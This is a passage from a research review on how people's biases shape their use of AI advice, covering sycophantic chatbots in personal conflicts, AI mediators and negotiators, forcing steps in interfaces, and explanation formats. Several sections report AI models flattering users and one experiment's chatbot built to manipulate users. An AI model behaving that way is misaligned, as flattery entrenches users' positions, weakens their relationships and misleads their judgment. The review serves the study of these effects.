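| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 |
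| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's supposed source (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about what happened and already had a view. Willingness to repair fell by about 10% in the live chat, which implies the average was still above the middle of the scale. The experiment measured intentions, so it does not show how many apologies the advice prevented.

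Nobody had judged the participants' real conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right. A higher rating from any one person therefore doesn't prove that person was mistaken. But the researchers assigned the two models at random, so the difference between the groups can't be due to the merits of their cases.

Neither a warm, human-like tone nor telling participants that the reply came from a person rather than an AI significantly changed either effect. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to offer much protection. The effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective, as one would expect if they took its agreement as an independent verdict.

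### Why people liked the flattering advice

The first version of the research, a preprint also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), covers the live chat and the first experiment with imagined conflicts. In both, participants rated the sycophantic advice about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

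The researchers suggest that people value seeing themselves as generous and honourable, and that sycophantic advice supports this self-image without requiring them to change. Alternatively, people may have judged the adviser's competence by its agreement with them, as the clinicians in the experiments on confirmation bias may have done. Ratings of quality and trust can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, companies that train models on users' ratings will tend to reward flattery.

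In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that the sycophantic AI was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. They suggest this may have made users focus on themselves and so become less willing to make amends, but they analyzed only what the AI wrote. Researchers could test this explanation by giving everyone the same verdict and varying only whether the reply discusses the other person.

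### Compared with a neutral adviser

Cheng and colleagues had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. In the imagined conflicts, participants who weren't flattered got a reply that sided with the community against them. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves, rather than from flattery making them surer.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a preregistered study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more or reduce their perspective-taking. This counts against the idea that flattery works by making people forget the other side,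 but it does not contradict the main results of Cheng and colleagues, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right oneself, and the two studies used different comparison groups.

Their main study followed 1,364 people over three weeks. Some discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and a control group had no AI. People with the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one, which also suggests that the measured effect of sycophancy depends on the comparison group.

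Repeated flattery affected how people felt about their relationships. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic AI became more inclined to ask it for advice relative to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with others. People in the neutral group felt less understood by the AI than by the people in their lives, by an average of 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 in the sycophantic group.

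In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and were more likely to feel they had already discussed the matter enough. If this holds in a dispute, the elder sister may stop talking to the people most likely to tell her she is being unfair. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this directly, and their participants discussed careers and habits as well as conflicts.

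People may seek out sycophantic advice even after trying the alternatives. When 500 people talked to all three kinds of AI, unlabeled, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice. These answers are better explained by people enjoying affirmation than by their mistaking flattery for competence.

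### Preparing one side for mediation

Mediators often talk to each party separately before a joint meeting, to find out what they want and help them think about the other side. But *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantive discussions before the first session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases. An AI could make such preparation much cheaper, but like the elder sister's chatbot, it would get only one side's account.

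Bergen and Kraus asked students to prepare for a quarrel with two fictional roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty students talked to an AI system for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Students in both groups came away trusting the mediator more and feeling more confident of a good outcome for everyone. Neither group became significantly better prepared to understand the roommates' point of view.

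About 37% of the AI's messages contained affirmation, compared with 19% of the human mediators'. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (by 0.20 points on a five-point scale), which Bergen and Kraus interpret as entrenchment. Students with a human mediator rated the issues as less important than before (by 0.36 points).

With such small groups, the difference could easily be due to chance or to individual mediators. Higher importance ratings also don't necessarily make a deal harder to reach. If a student rates chores, guests and quiet hours 0.2 points higher each, her priorities stay the same, and so do the trades she should be willing to make.

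The researchers then told the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how a roommate might see things. They also tightened a second AI module that checked each message before the student saw it. In the first study, this module had rejected only 2.6% of messages, partly because a message can be harmless on its own while a long run of similar ones is not. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 17%, and the checking module intervened in 22% of messages. Unlike the first AI group, these students became significantly more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. The main results do not include new importance ratings, so they don't show whether the less flattering version made students more flexible.

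The system was better than the human mediators at inferring what students wanted, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. Accurate knowledge of each side's priorities could help a mediator find deals that the two sides miss because of a fixed-pie belief, but only if someone combines the information from both sides.

### Mediators that hear both sides

Automated mediation is older than today's language models. In *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019), Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues paired 48 Jewish students with 48 Arab students at the University of Haifa. Each pair created an illustrated story about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, choosing from 157 prepared phrases in their own languages. Experts had labelled each phrase by whether it would escalate or calm the conflict.

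The automated mediator followed fixed rules. If the story remained too neutral, it asked the students to express their own views. Once the conflict had escalated, it asked for ideas for resolving it. If one student made more than two-thirds of the contributions, it encouraged the other to take part. Half the pairs had this mediator, and the rest had a human one.

After the session, students were less angry with the other group, more willing to learn about it and more positive in their attitude to the conflict. Their willingness to compromise did not change significantly. Results were mostly similar with the human and automated mediators, but the statistical test could rule out only fairly large differences. The two doctoral students who served as human mediators had also helped write the automated mediator's messages, which makes the similarity less surprising. The experiment was planned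 without an unmediated group because pairs in pilot sessions failed to finish a story without help, so it cannot show how much either kind of mediator contributed.

Students trusted the automated mediator less than the human one (4.44 against 5.15 on a six-point scale), yet 36 of the 48 who used it thought it was a person. Prejudice against machines therefore can't explain most of the gap unless the other 12 students trusted it very little. Its repetitive or badly timed messages may have lowered their trust.

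Hale and Gratch tested a mediator built on recent language models in the dispute over the basketball jersey. They recruited 164 people to play the seller against an AI buyer. Sellers had no mediator, an untrained human mediator recruited online, or an AI mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see how many points each side had assigned to each issue.

| | No mediator | Human mediator | AI mediator |
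|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 59 | 50 | 55 |
| Ended without agreement | 54% | 58% | 47% |
| Chances to intervene that the mediator used to suggest a trade | – | 7% | 38% |

The differences in how many disputes failed were not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the 11-point gap between human and AI mediators has a margin of error of about 19 points.

The evidence that the AI calmed the sellers is stronger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 before the AI intervened to 0.18 afterwards. Mediators tend to step in when people are angry, and anger often fades by itself, so some fall was likely anyway. To allow for this, Hale and Gratch took disputes that had no mediator and had the same AI mark where it would have intervened. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points, or after a human mediator's messages.

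However, a language model also rated the emotions. Its ratings of anger correlated moderately with those of human readers (0.58), but its ratings of sadness and fear barely did (0.10 and 0.03). The measure of negative emotion combined all three.

The AI may also have helped people overcome the fixed-pie belief. When the two sides' priorities differed more, sellers gained more with the AI mediator than with a human one (p = 0.04). The same effect on both sides' combined points was marginal (p = 0.056). The AI's frequent suggestions of trades could explain this, since human mediators had the same information about priorities but rarely used it. The experiment did not measure whether sellers saw the buyer's gain as their loss, so the better deals in some disputes don't establish that beliefs changed.

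The main reason for caution is that the buyer was an AI. An AI might respond more readily to another AI's suggestions than an angry customer would, and the buyer's score made up half of the combined score. Professional mediators might also have done better than the untrained ones. In a real dispute, a mediator would have to find out what each side wanted, and people might exaggerate their demands.

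Some AI systems are designed to find common ground in larger groups. Bergen and Kraus describe the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system that generates possible group statements on social or political issues and ranks them by how much it predicts each participant will like them. Such a system can take account of everyone's views instead of flattering one person. But a statement may win broad approval because it is vague, so approval alone doesn't show that people have become less biased about each other. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, 2025) documents a similar use of AI among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

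### Advisers, coaches and delegates

An AI can also bargain on someone's behalf. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Players valued the chips differently, so some trades made both sides better off. Each person played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player planned to make. A delegate chose and made the move itself. Players could also act without the AI.

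In an earlier experiment without AI, groups achieved 53.7% of the possible gains. People tended to trade cautiously and swap chips one for one, which seemed fair but missed some of the possible gains.

| AI available | Group gains compared with no AI (percentage points) | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 19% |

The remaining players preferred no AI. The most popular form of help therefore brought almost no benefit. The delegate's gain was significant on its own (p = 0.03) but not after correcting for the three comparisons (p = 0.10). If the estimate is right, groups with delegates achieved about 62% of the possible gains, more than the 59.5% that groups made up entirely of the AI achieved in simulations. Some of the gain may therefore be due to chance or to differences between the players in this experiment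 and those in the earlier one.

Delegates proposed larger and less even trades, and players who accepted these trades gained more. Even people who made all their own offers seemed to do better when delegates were available, though this result was not significant after correction either. If it holds up, an AI acting for one side can also help the other, contrary to the fixed-pie belief. When people could edit the adviser's offers or ignore the coach, they often returned to more conventional trades.

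Players with a coach kept their first offer 69.5% of the time, and their first decision to accept or reject someone else's offer 96% of the time. They sometimes did so against the coach's recommendation. Players may have anchored on their own answers, but the percentages alone don't show this, because keeping a plan is sensible when the coach approves of it. The game lacked the anger and history of a real dispute, so it is better evidence about missed trades than about resentment or blame.

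### Reactions to an AI's proposal

No study appears to have directly tested whether people anchor on settlements that an AI proposes. The effect is inferred from experiments on estimates and diagnoses. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) examines anchoring in price negotiations, but language models play both the buyer and the seller. In some simulations the seller is told to use an anchor, and in others the buyer is also warned about it.

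People may move towards an AI's figure without being anchored by it. Suppose a landlord wants to keep £2,000 of a tenant's deposit, the tenant offers £400, and an AI proposes £1,500. Both may accept because a figure from outside the dispute lets them stop arguing, even if neither has changed their view of what is fair. To test for anchoring, researchers could give pairs the same facts, propose £900 to some and £1,500 to others, explain that the figure was chosen at random, and then ask each person privately what would be fair. It would be anchoring if the private answers followed the proposal, but if only the agreements did, the figure would just have helped the pairs settle.

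No study seems to have directly tested reactive devaluation of an AI mediator's proposals either. The nearest evidence concerns parties that people believe to be AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain over 12 points in groups of three, where any two could make a deal. All the players were human, but the researchers told players that some of the others were AI.

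In groups with both labels, AI-labelled players earned about 18% less than human-labelled players. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. AI-labelled players took part in slightly fewer deals (83.5% of rounds against 88.2%), but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. Describing the AI as acting for a human did not clearly reduce the penalty. A person who sends an AI to negotiate may therefore receive worse offers, which could offset some of the gains from better trades.

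The experiment doesn't show why. People may have thought an AI deserved less, or expected it to accept less, which would make a low offer a reasonable strategy. Godazgar and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people may judge an AI's offers as less appropriate even when it acts for someone else. That is closer to reactive devaluation, but the AI there represents an opponent, while a mediator is supposed to be neutral.

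A neutral AI might escape some of the suspicion that human mediators face. Zancanaro and colleagues wanted an automated mediator partly because a human mediator's ethnicity could make one side feel at a disadvantage. In the 2002 research on peace proposals, Arabs and Jewish "hawks" saw a proposal attributed to a dovish Israeli government as relatively bad for their own side, but Jewish "doves" did not. Reactions depended on how people regarded the source, so the same AI could seem neutral or hostile depending on who had brought it in. The younger sister might accept 40% from a mediator both sisters had chosen but reject it from the chatbot that had been advising her sister.

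## Designs that change when advice appears and how much thought it demands

If the younger sister had written down what she thought was fair before she heard the proposal of 40%, the figure might have influenced her less. Some designers of AI systems apply the same idea through cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps that make people think before they accept a recommendation. The recommendation stays the same, but people see it later or have to do something first.

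### Interrupting quick acceptance

The idea comes from medicine, where diagnostic errors often result from bias or putting information together badly, rather than from a lack of knowledge. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes two remedies. Medical schools can teach doctors about biases to improve their later decisions, or hospitals can introduce a checklist or a compulsory pause while doctors are making a decision. Studies cited in the paper found the second approach more effective.

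Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people rarely examine each recommendation and explanation. Instead, they form a general rule, such as "this program is usually right", and apply it quickly. If so, a better explanation won't help, because people won't read it closely. The experiment in *To Trust or to Think* tested three ways to interrupt this habit:

- **Answer first.** The person records an answer, then sees the recommendation and may revise. This targets anchoring on the AI. It also makes people look at the whole case, so they may notice a problem that the AI has not flagged.
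- **Wait.** The recommendation appears after a delay. This targets automation bias, on the assumption that people use the delay to form a view of their own and then compare the recommendation with it.
- **Ask for it.** The recommendation stays hidden until the person clicks a button. This also targets automation bias, but it has a second purpose. Unsolicited advice that contradicts someone's first idea can provoke resistance, and people may be more open to advice they have requested.

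None of the three forcing techniques directly targets confirmation bias, since someone who has formed a view can still accept the AI's agreement without question. Another forcing technique from medicine, asking a doctor to rule out an alternative diagnosis, addresses it more directly.

### Finding the carbohydrates

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. Workers had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI was right on 75% of the meals. On the rest, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and proposed replacing another ingredient.

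Each worker answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different design in each block. Some designs had no AI. Others showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. The rest used one of the three forcing steps, and the "wait" version had a 30-second delay. The table shows how well workers identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing step |
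|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Wrong recommendations with an immediate explanation lowered people's accuracy by 41 points. The forcing designs reduced that loss by 19 points, but people without any AI still did much better on these questions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

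Forcing did not make people significantly more accurate overall, apparently because it raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right, as it was on three-quarters of the questions. The overall scores in the table imply that, when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and 67% with a forcing step. A loss this small could be due to chance.

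If both effects stayed the same, they would cancel out with an AI that is right about 79% of the time. With one that is right 90% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by 2.6 points. Real effects will vary with the task.

### Who benefits, and who likes it

People differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants at the median score and concluded that forcing helped the upper half more. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) rose from 2% to 11% in the upper half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half, where the increase was not statistically significant.

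The gap nearly disappears on the simpler measure of finding the right ingredient to remove, which forcing raised from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half. With forcing, the share of wrong suggestions that people followed also fell by about a quarter in both halves, from 77% to 57% in the upper and from 50% to 37% in the lower. The evidence that forcing widens inequality is therefore suggestive and depends on the harder part of the task.

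The experiment is also well known for finding that people dislike the designs that protect them best. On average, people found the forcing designs significantly more complex. They also trusted these designs slightly less (3.72 against 3.91 on a five-point scale) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant.

The claimed trade-off rests mainly on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse. That could happen even if every design were equally popular, because people who trust an AI tend to follow it when it is wrong. Better evidence comes from people who enjoy effortful thinking, who rated the forcing designs significantly lower on trust and preference although they seemed to benefit the most from them.

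### Radiologists who looked first

A forcing step may disrupt the habits of experienced professionals, whereas online workers have no established way of judging photographs of meals. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who examined 40 X-rays of dogs, checking each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own judgments first, then saw the output and could revise. The researchers treated the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer.

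| | AI shown at once | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| X-rays on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only findings on which radiologists were expected to agree most.

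Radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice resisted more of the wrong advice but also used less of the right advice. The AI alone was 94% accurate, so they had few chances to benefit from resisting wrong advice. With 19 participants, the experiment could not reliably detect accuracy differences as small as the ones it found.

An analysis by Fogliato and colleagues comes close to isolating a bias. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, and radiologists could see the flag and the confidence figure. A finding at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%, so the flag should have made little difference. But they estimated that crossing the threshold raised the chance of a radiologist reporting the finding by 24 percentage points when the AI's output appeared at once, and by 11 points when radiologists made their own judgment before seeing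 it. Some radiologists may have reasonably taken the flag as the designers' advice about where to draw the line, but that would not explain why the flag had a larger effect when the output appeared at once.

Seeing the AI first mostly affected how radiologists reported minor findings. Among flagged findings that needed immediate care, they reported 67% when the AI was shown at once and 65% when they judged first. Perhaps they already examined these findings so carefully that having to judge first made little difference.

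Judging first did not take longer, but it was less popular. Radiologists who judged first rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They had to reopen work they considered finished, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest that this interruption made them more likely to disregard the advice.

### Does answering first create another anchor?

De Brito Duarte and Campos argue that people who answer before seeing an AI's suggestion may accept it without much thought if it agrees with their answer, and keep their own answer if it does not. On this view, answering first makes people anchor less on the AI but become more attached to their own answer.

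The radiologists who judged first probably changed too few of their judgments, so their results may support this less than they first seem to. They changed only 70 of 10,560 judgments, about 5% of those where the AI disagreed with them. At the end, they still disagreed with the AI on 11% of findings, and the AI was 94% accurate while they were 90% accurate. For yes/no findings, that four-point gap means the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements.

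But the other group, who hadn't recorded an earlier answer, ended up disagreeing with the AI almost as often, on 9% of findings. Commitment to an earlier answer therefore can't explain most of the disagreement. The order of the steps accounts for only about two percentage points, which could come from weaker anchoring on the AI, stronger attachment to a first answer, or both.

The meal experiment also allows an indirect comparison between people who committed to an answer before seeing the advice and people who had 30 seconds to think but recorded no initial answer. If commitment made people much more stubborn, the two groups should have performed differently. Their performance did not differ significantly, but each group had only about 44 participants, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

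Neither experiment measures the trade-off directly. A direct test would need three groups: one that records an answer before seeing the advice, one that studies the case for the same time without recording an answer, and one that sees the advice immediately. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of committing to an answer, and comparing the last two would show the effect of having time to think first.

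Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on who is usually right. If q is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, answering first improves accuracy in disagreements when

(1 − q) × rise in holding rate > q × fall in switching rate

The AI was right in two-thirds of disagreements here, so the holding rate must rise by more than twice as much as the switching rate falls.

When the advice comes from a language model, users should also keep their first answer out of the conversation. In the clinical trial described earlier, the AI's output often repeated the clinician's own diagnoses when they were included in its input. A clinician who types in her answer to avoid anchoring on the AI may therefore have that answer repeated to her.

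### Partial solutions and written replies

Later research has not settled when forcing works. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found a negative effect and six found no explicit effect. These counts cover all kinds of interventions, including explanations, so they show only that interventions often fail to improve appropriate reliance.

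Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise a study in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, and they worked especially badly for people with a low need for cognition. This is consistent with the concern that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think hard.

A more recent idea is to show only part of the AI's solution. In a maze, for example, the AI might draw the first half of the route and leave the person to find the rest. The person can't simply accept a half-drawn route, and a mistake in it may become obvious when they try to continue. In an experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. The cost-benefit account of checking may explain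 this, since a complete route is easier to verify than half of one.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing in longer conversations. Their 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program warned some participants whenever it detected manipulation, while others got a briefing beforehand. Half of each group also had to write something in response.

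The 18-point fall in compliance described earlier came from the immediate warning without a written reply, the only version with a significant effect. With the written reply, compliance fell by about 9 points and did not differ significantly from compliance with no warning or with the warning alone. Adding the reply brought no detectable benefit, but with only 30 people in each group, the result doesn't show that it made the warning less effective. The researchers suggest that composing a reply may distract people from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention.

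### Showing writers what they have borrowed

Open-ended writing often has no right answer to compare with the AI's, so a writer may instead want to know how much of the wording, structure or tone came from the system. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people to write an analysis and a creative piece about a short story, with an AI suggestion for one of the two. They compared every text with the suggestion for its task, including texts by people who had not seen it. Those texts matter because two texts about the same story will share some words anyway.

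In the analytical task, where the AI supplied a complete answer, the share of words in common rose from 10.4% without the suggestion to 12.8% with it. Agreement in positive or negative tone roughly doubled, from 0.070 to 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the creative task, where people saw just bullet points, agreement in tone was the only measure that increased significantly. This difference may be because an outline leaves writers more room for their own ideas, or because the tasks themselves differed.

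Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with bars that show, as people write, how closely their draft resembles the AI text they have consulted. It doesn't block anything or ask for an answer first. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. One worked to lower the bars, while another concluded from them that there was room to use more of the AI's text. The test had no comparison group, so it shows how writers might use such feedback but not whether it reduces reliance.

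Borrowing also differs from overreliance. The suggestions in the first study contained no errors, and Welzel and Vincent did not grade the results. A writer who rephrases a false claim could lower the similarity score without removing the mistake.

### Stopping people from inheriting an AI's errors

The designs described so far are meant to improve decisions made with the AI present. In earlier experiments, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute found that people kept making an AI's systematic errors after they stopped getting its help. Their paper *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) tested whether a simple message could prevent this. In three experiments, participants classified images of tissue from fictitious patients. Those with AI help had it for 60 images, then classified 25 more alone.

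The first experiment, with 175 people, varied how the researchers described the AI's accuracy. One group read that it was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. People told how often the AI was wrong accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people told how often it was right, and they later made fewer errors on their own. The two descriptions contain the same information, so the difference is a framing effect, which designers can use to make people more careful.

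In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can make mistakes and be biased also reduced the errors people adopted from it. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI from the start. Warned participants who had AI help still made more errors than this group, so the warning protected them only partly. Whether the AI wrongly diagnosed healthy patients or missed sick ones made no significant difference.

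Vicente and Matute describe the warnings as a way to help people decide when to use the AI and when to trust themselves. But the task was unusually well suited to this. In the earlier experiments, people could classify the images well on their own and easily notice the AI's errors, so they lost little by becoming more sceptical. A junior doctor who needs the AI's knowledge could lose more by ignoring good advice, and she would find a systematic error harder to notice if she didn't yet know the correct rule.

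### The cost of friction

A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to every 100 cases. Staff may also find a forcing step annoying and stop using the tool, or type any first answer to get past it. Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust*, also caution that countering people's biases may reduce their control over their own decisions.

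Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite security research in which people became used to repeated warnings and responded to them less, although changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. A forcing step that works for 12 questions may therefore work less well after a month of daily use, and the experiments on meals and X-rays were too short to show whether it does. In another study they cite, people often disregarded messages that interrupted a task, but did so much less when the same messages came at a quieter moment.

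These drawbacks are a reason to use friction selectively. Buçinca and colleagues propose forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition.

Suppose an AI handles 100 cases. It is confident about 80 and gets 76 of them right. It is unsure about the other 20 and gets 12 right. Assume forcing has the same effects as in the meal experiment, a gain of 19 points when the AI is wrong and a loss of 5 when it is right.

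| Where the interface forces people to think | Expected change in correct decisions | Total waiting time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 cases | −2.1 | 50 minutes |
| The 20 uncertain cases | +0.9 | 10 minutes |

Selective forcing turns a loss into a small gain here, but it does not address the AI's four confident errors. People may also take the absence of a forcing step as a sign that a case is safe. When Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time for low-confidence predictions, overall accuracy hardly changed, so it isn't yet clear that selective forcing works as well in practice as it does in this calculation.

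Designers also have to decide whether to slow down agreement or disagreement with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons, or get a second opinion, when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. This could prevent careless rejection of good advice, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. In the experiment on company emissions, workers marked fewer of the AI's errors when marking each one meant extra work.

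## Designs that change what the explanation says

Forcing steps leave the explanation as it is, but designers can also change what it contains. Suppose a family doctor examines a dark spot on a patient's back. She thinks it is a keratosis, a common harmless growth, but an AI system classifies the photograph as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The system could present its output in several ways:

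| Format | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Reasons for the recommendation only | "Melanoma. The spot has an uneven border and a blue-grey area." |
| Reasons for and against each option | Melanoma: blue-grey area for, waxy surface against. Keratosis: waxy surface for, blue-grey area against. |
| Contrast with her likely answer | "Many doctors would choose keratosis because the surface is waxy. Melanoma is more likely because of the blue-grey area." |
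| Similar past cases | Five similar photographs with biopsy results: four melanomas and one keratosis |
| Question | "If this is a keratosis, what explains the blue-grey area?" |
| Statement of uncertainty | "Melanoma 65%, keratosis 30%, other 5%" |

The first format is the ordinary explanation, which can make people accept recommendations whether they are right or wrong. The other formats are attempts to avoid this.

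### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes leaving out the recommendation. He imagines two friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. Miller thinks current systems are too much like Bluster. He calls his alternative evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven decision support.

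Miller argues that when a doctor receives a diagnosis with an explanation, they have to work out why the system chose that diagnosis. If they receive evidence about several diagnoses instead, they can keep working out what is wrong with the patient. He draws on research by Gary Klein and colleagues, who found that experts use intuition to narrow a problem down to a few likely options and then look for evidence about each one. A recommendation can interrupt this process by fixing their attention on a single option.

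Evaluative AI should therefore reduce automation bias and anchoring on the AI's answer. But it could worsen confirmation bias if people choose which options to examine. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes a version that works this way, showing evidence only on request. Miller intends the approach for infrequent, medium- or high-stakes decisions where people have time to explore.

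A tool described in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to skin cancer. It shows positive and negative evidence for each diagnosis, using a measure called weight of evidence. In its usual form, the weight of a feature is

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | diagnosis) / P(feature | any other diagnosis)]

Suppose a blue-grey area is four times as common in melanomas as in other spots, and a waxy surface is half as common. With base-2 logarithms, these features have weights of +2 and −1. If they are independent given the diagnosis, their total of +1 doubles the odds of melanoma, so odds of 1:9 would become 2:9, a probability of about 18%. Melanoma is still unlikely even though the evidence favours it, and a doctor who misses this has neglected the base rate. She can also add up the weights for each diagnosis to see which one the AI favours, so she may still anchor on its view.

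*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared hypothesis-driven support with recommendations and with explanations alone, using lay participants. The hypothesis-driven group had the best Brier scores, which average the squared gap between people's stated probabilities and the truth. They took about as long as people given recommendations but relied less on wrong answers, and they underrelied less than people given only explanations. However, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* found no significant improvement in performance, and its participants made little use of the evidence they were given in place of a recommendation.

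### General doubt or better discrimination

If people reject more wrong recommendations after seeing reasons against them, they may have become better at spotting errors, or just more doubtful about everything. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes/no judgments, separates the two. Let H be the share of right recommendations a person accepts and F the share of wrong ones. The function Z converts each share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then

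sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A higher d′ means the person is better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and a higher c means they are more reluctant to accept any recommendation.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses both measures in an experiment with 290 participants and five conditions, from no AI to evidence without a recommendation. The table applies them to three hypothetical displays:

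| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy if AI is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the recommendation only | 90% | 50% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 82% | 70% |
| Two-sided, causing general doubt | 75% | 27% | 1.3 | 0.0 | 75% | 74% |
| Two-sided, improving discrimination | 90% | 27% | 1.9 | −0.3 | 87% | 82% |

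As with the sceptics who checked emissions claims, general doubt helps only when the AI is often wrong. In an experiment with many AI errors, such doubt can therefore look like better judgment.

### Arguments for both answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two-sided arguments with a model that was right 75% of the time. They were studying scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check AI systems that know more than they do.

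In their first study, 192 online workers answered four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose them so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four, and told participants the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants gave a first answer with a probability, talked to the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Before the conversation, half of them also read an argument from the model for each possible answer.

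Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers. The table compares the two groups after the conversation. The odds are those participants gave to the model's answer.

| | Arguments for both answers | No arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 69% |
| Typical increase in the odds given to the model's answer | 2.9 times | 5.0 times |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

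The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that the arguments improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong, with no matching loss where it was right.

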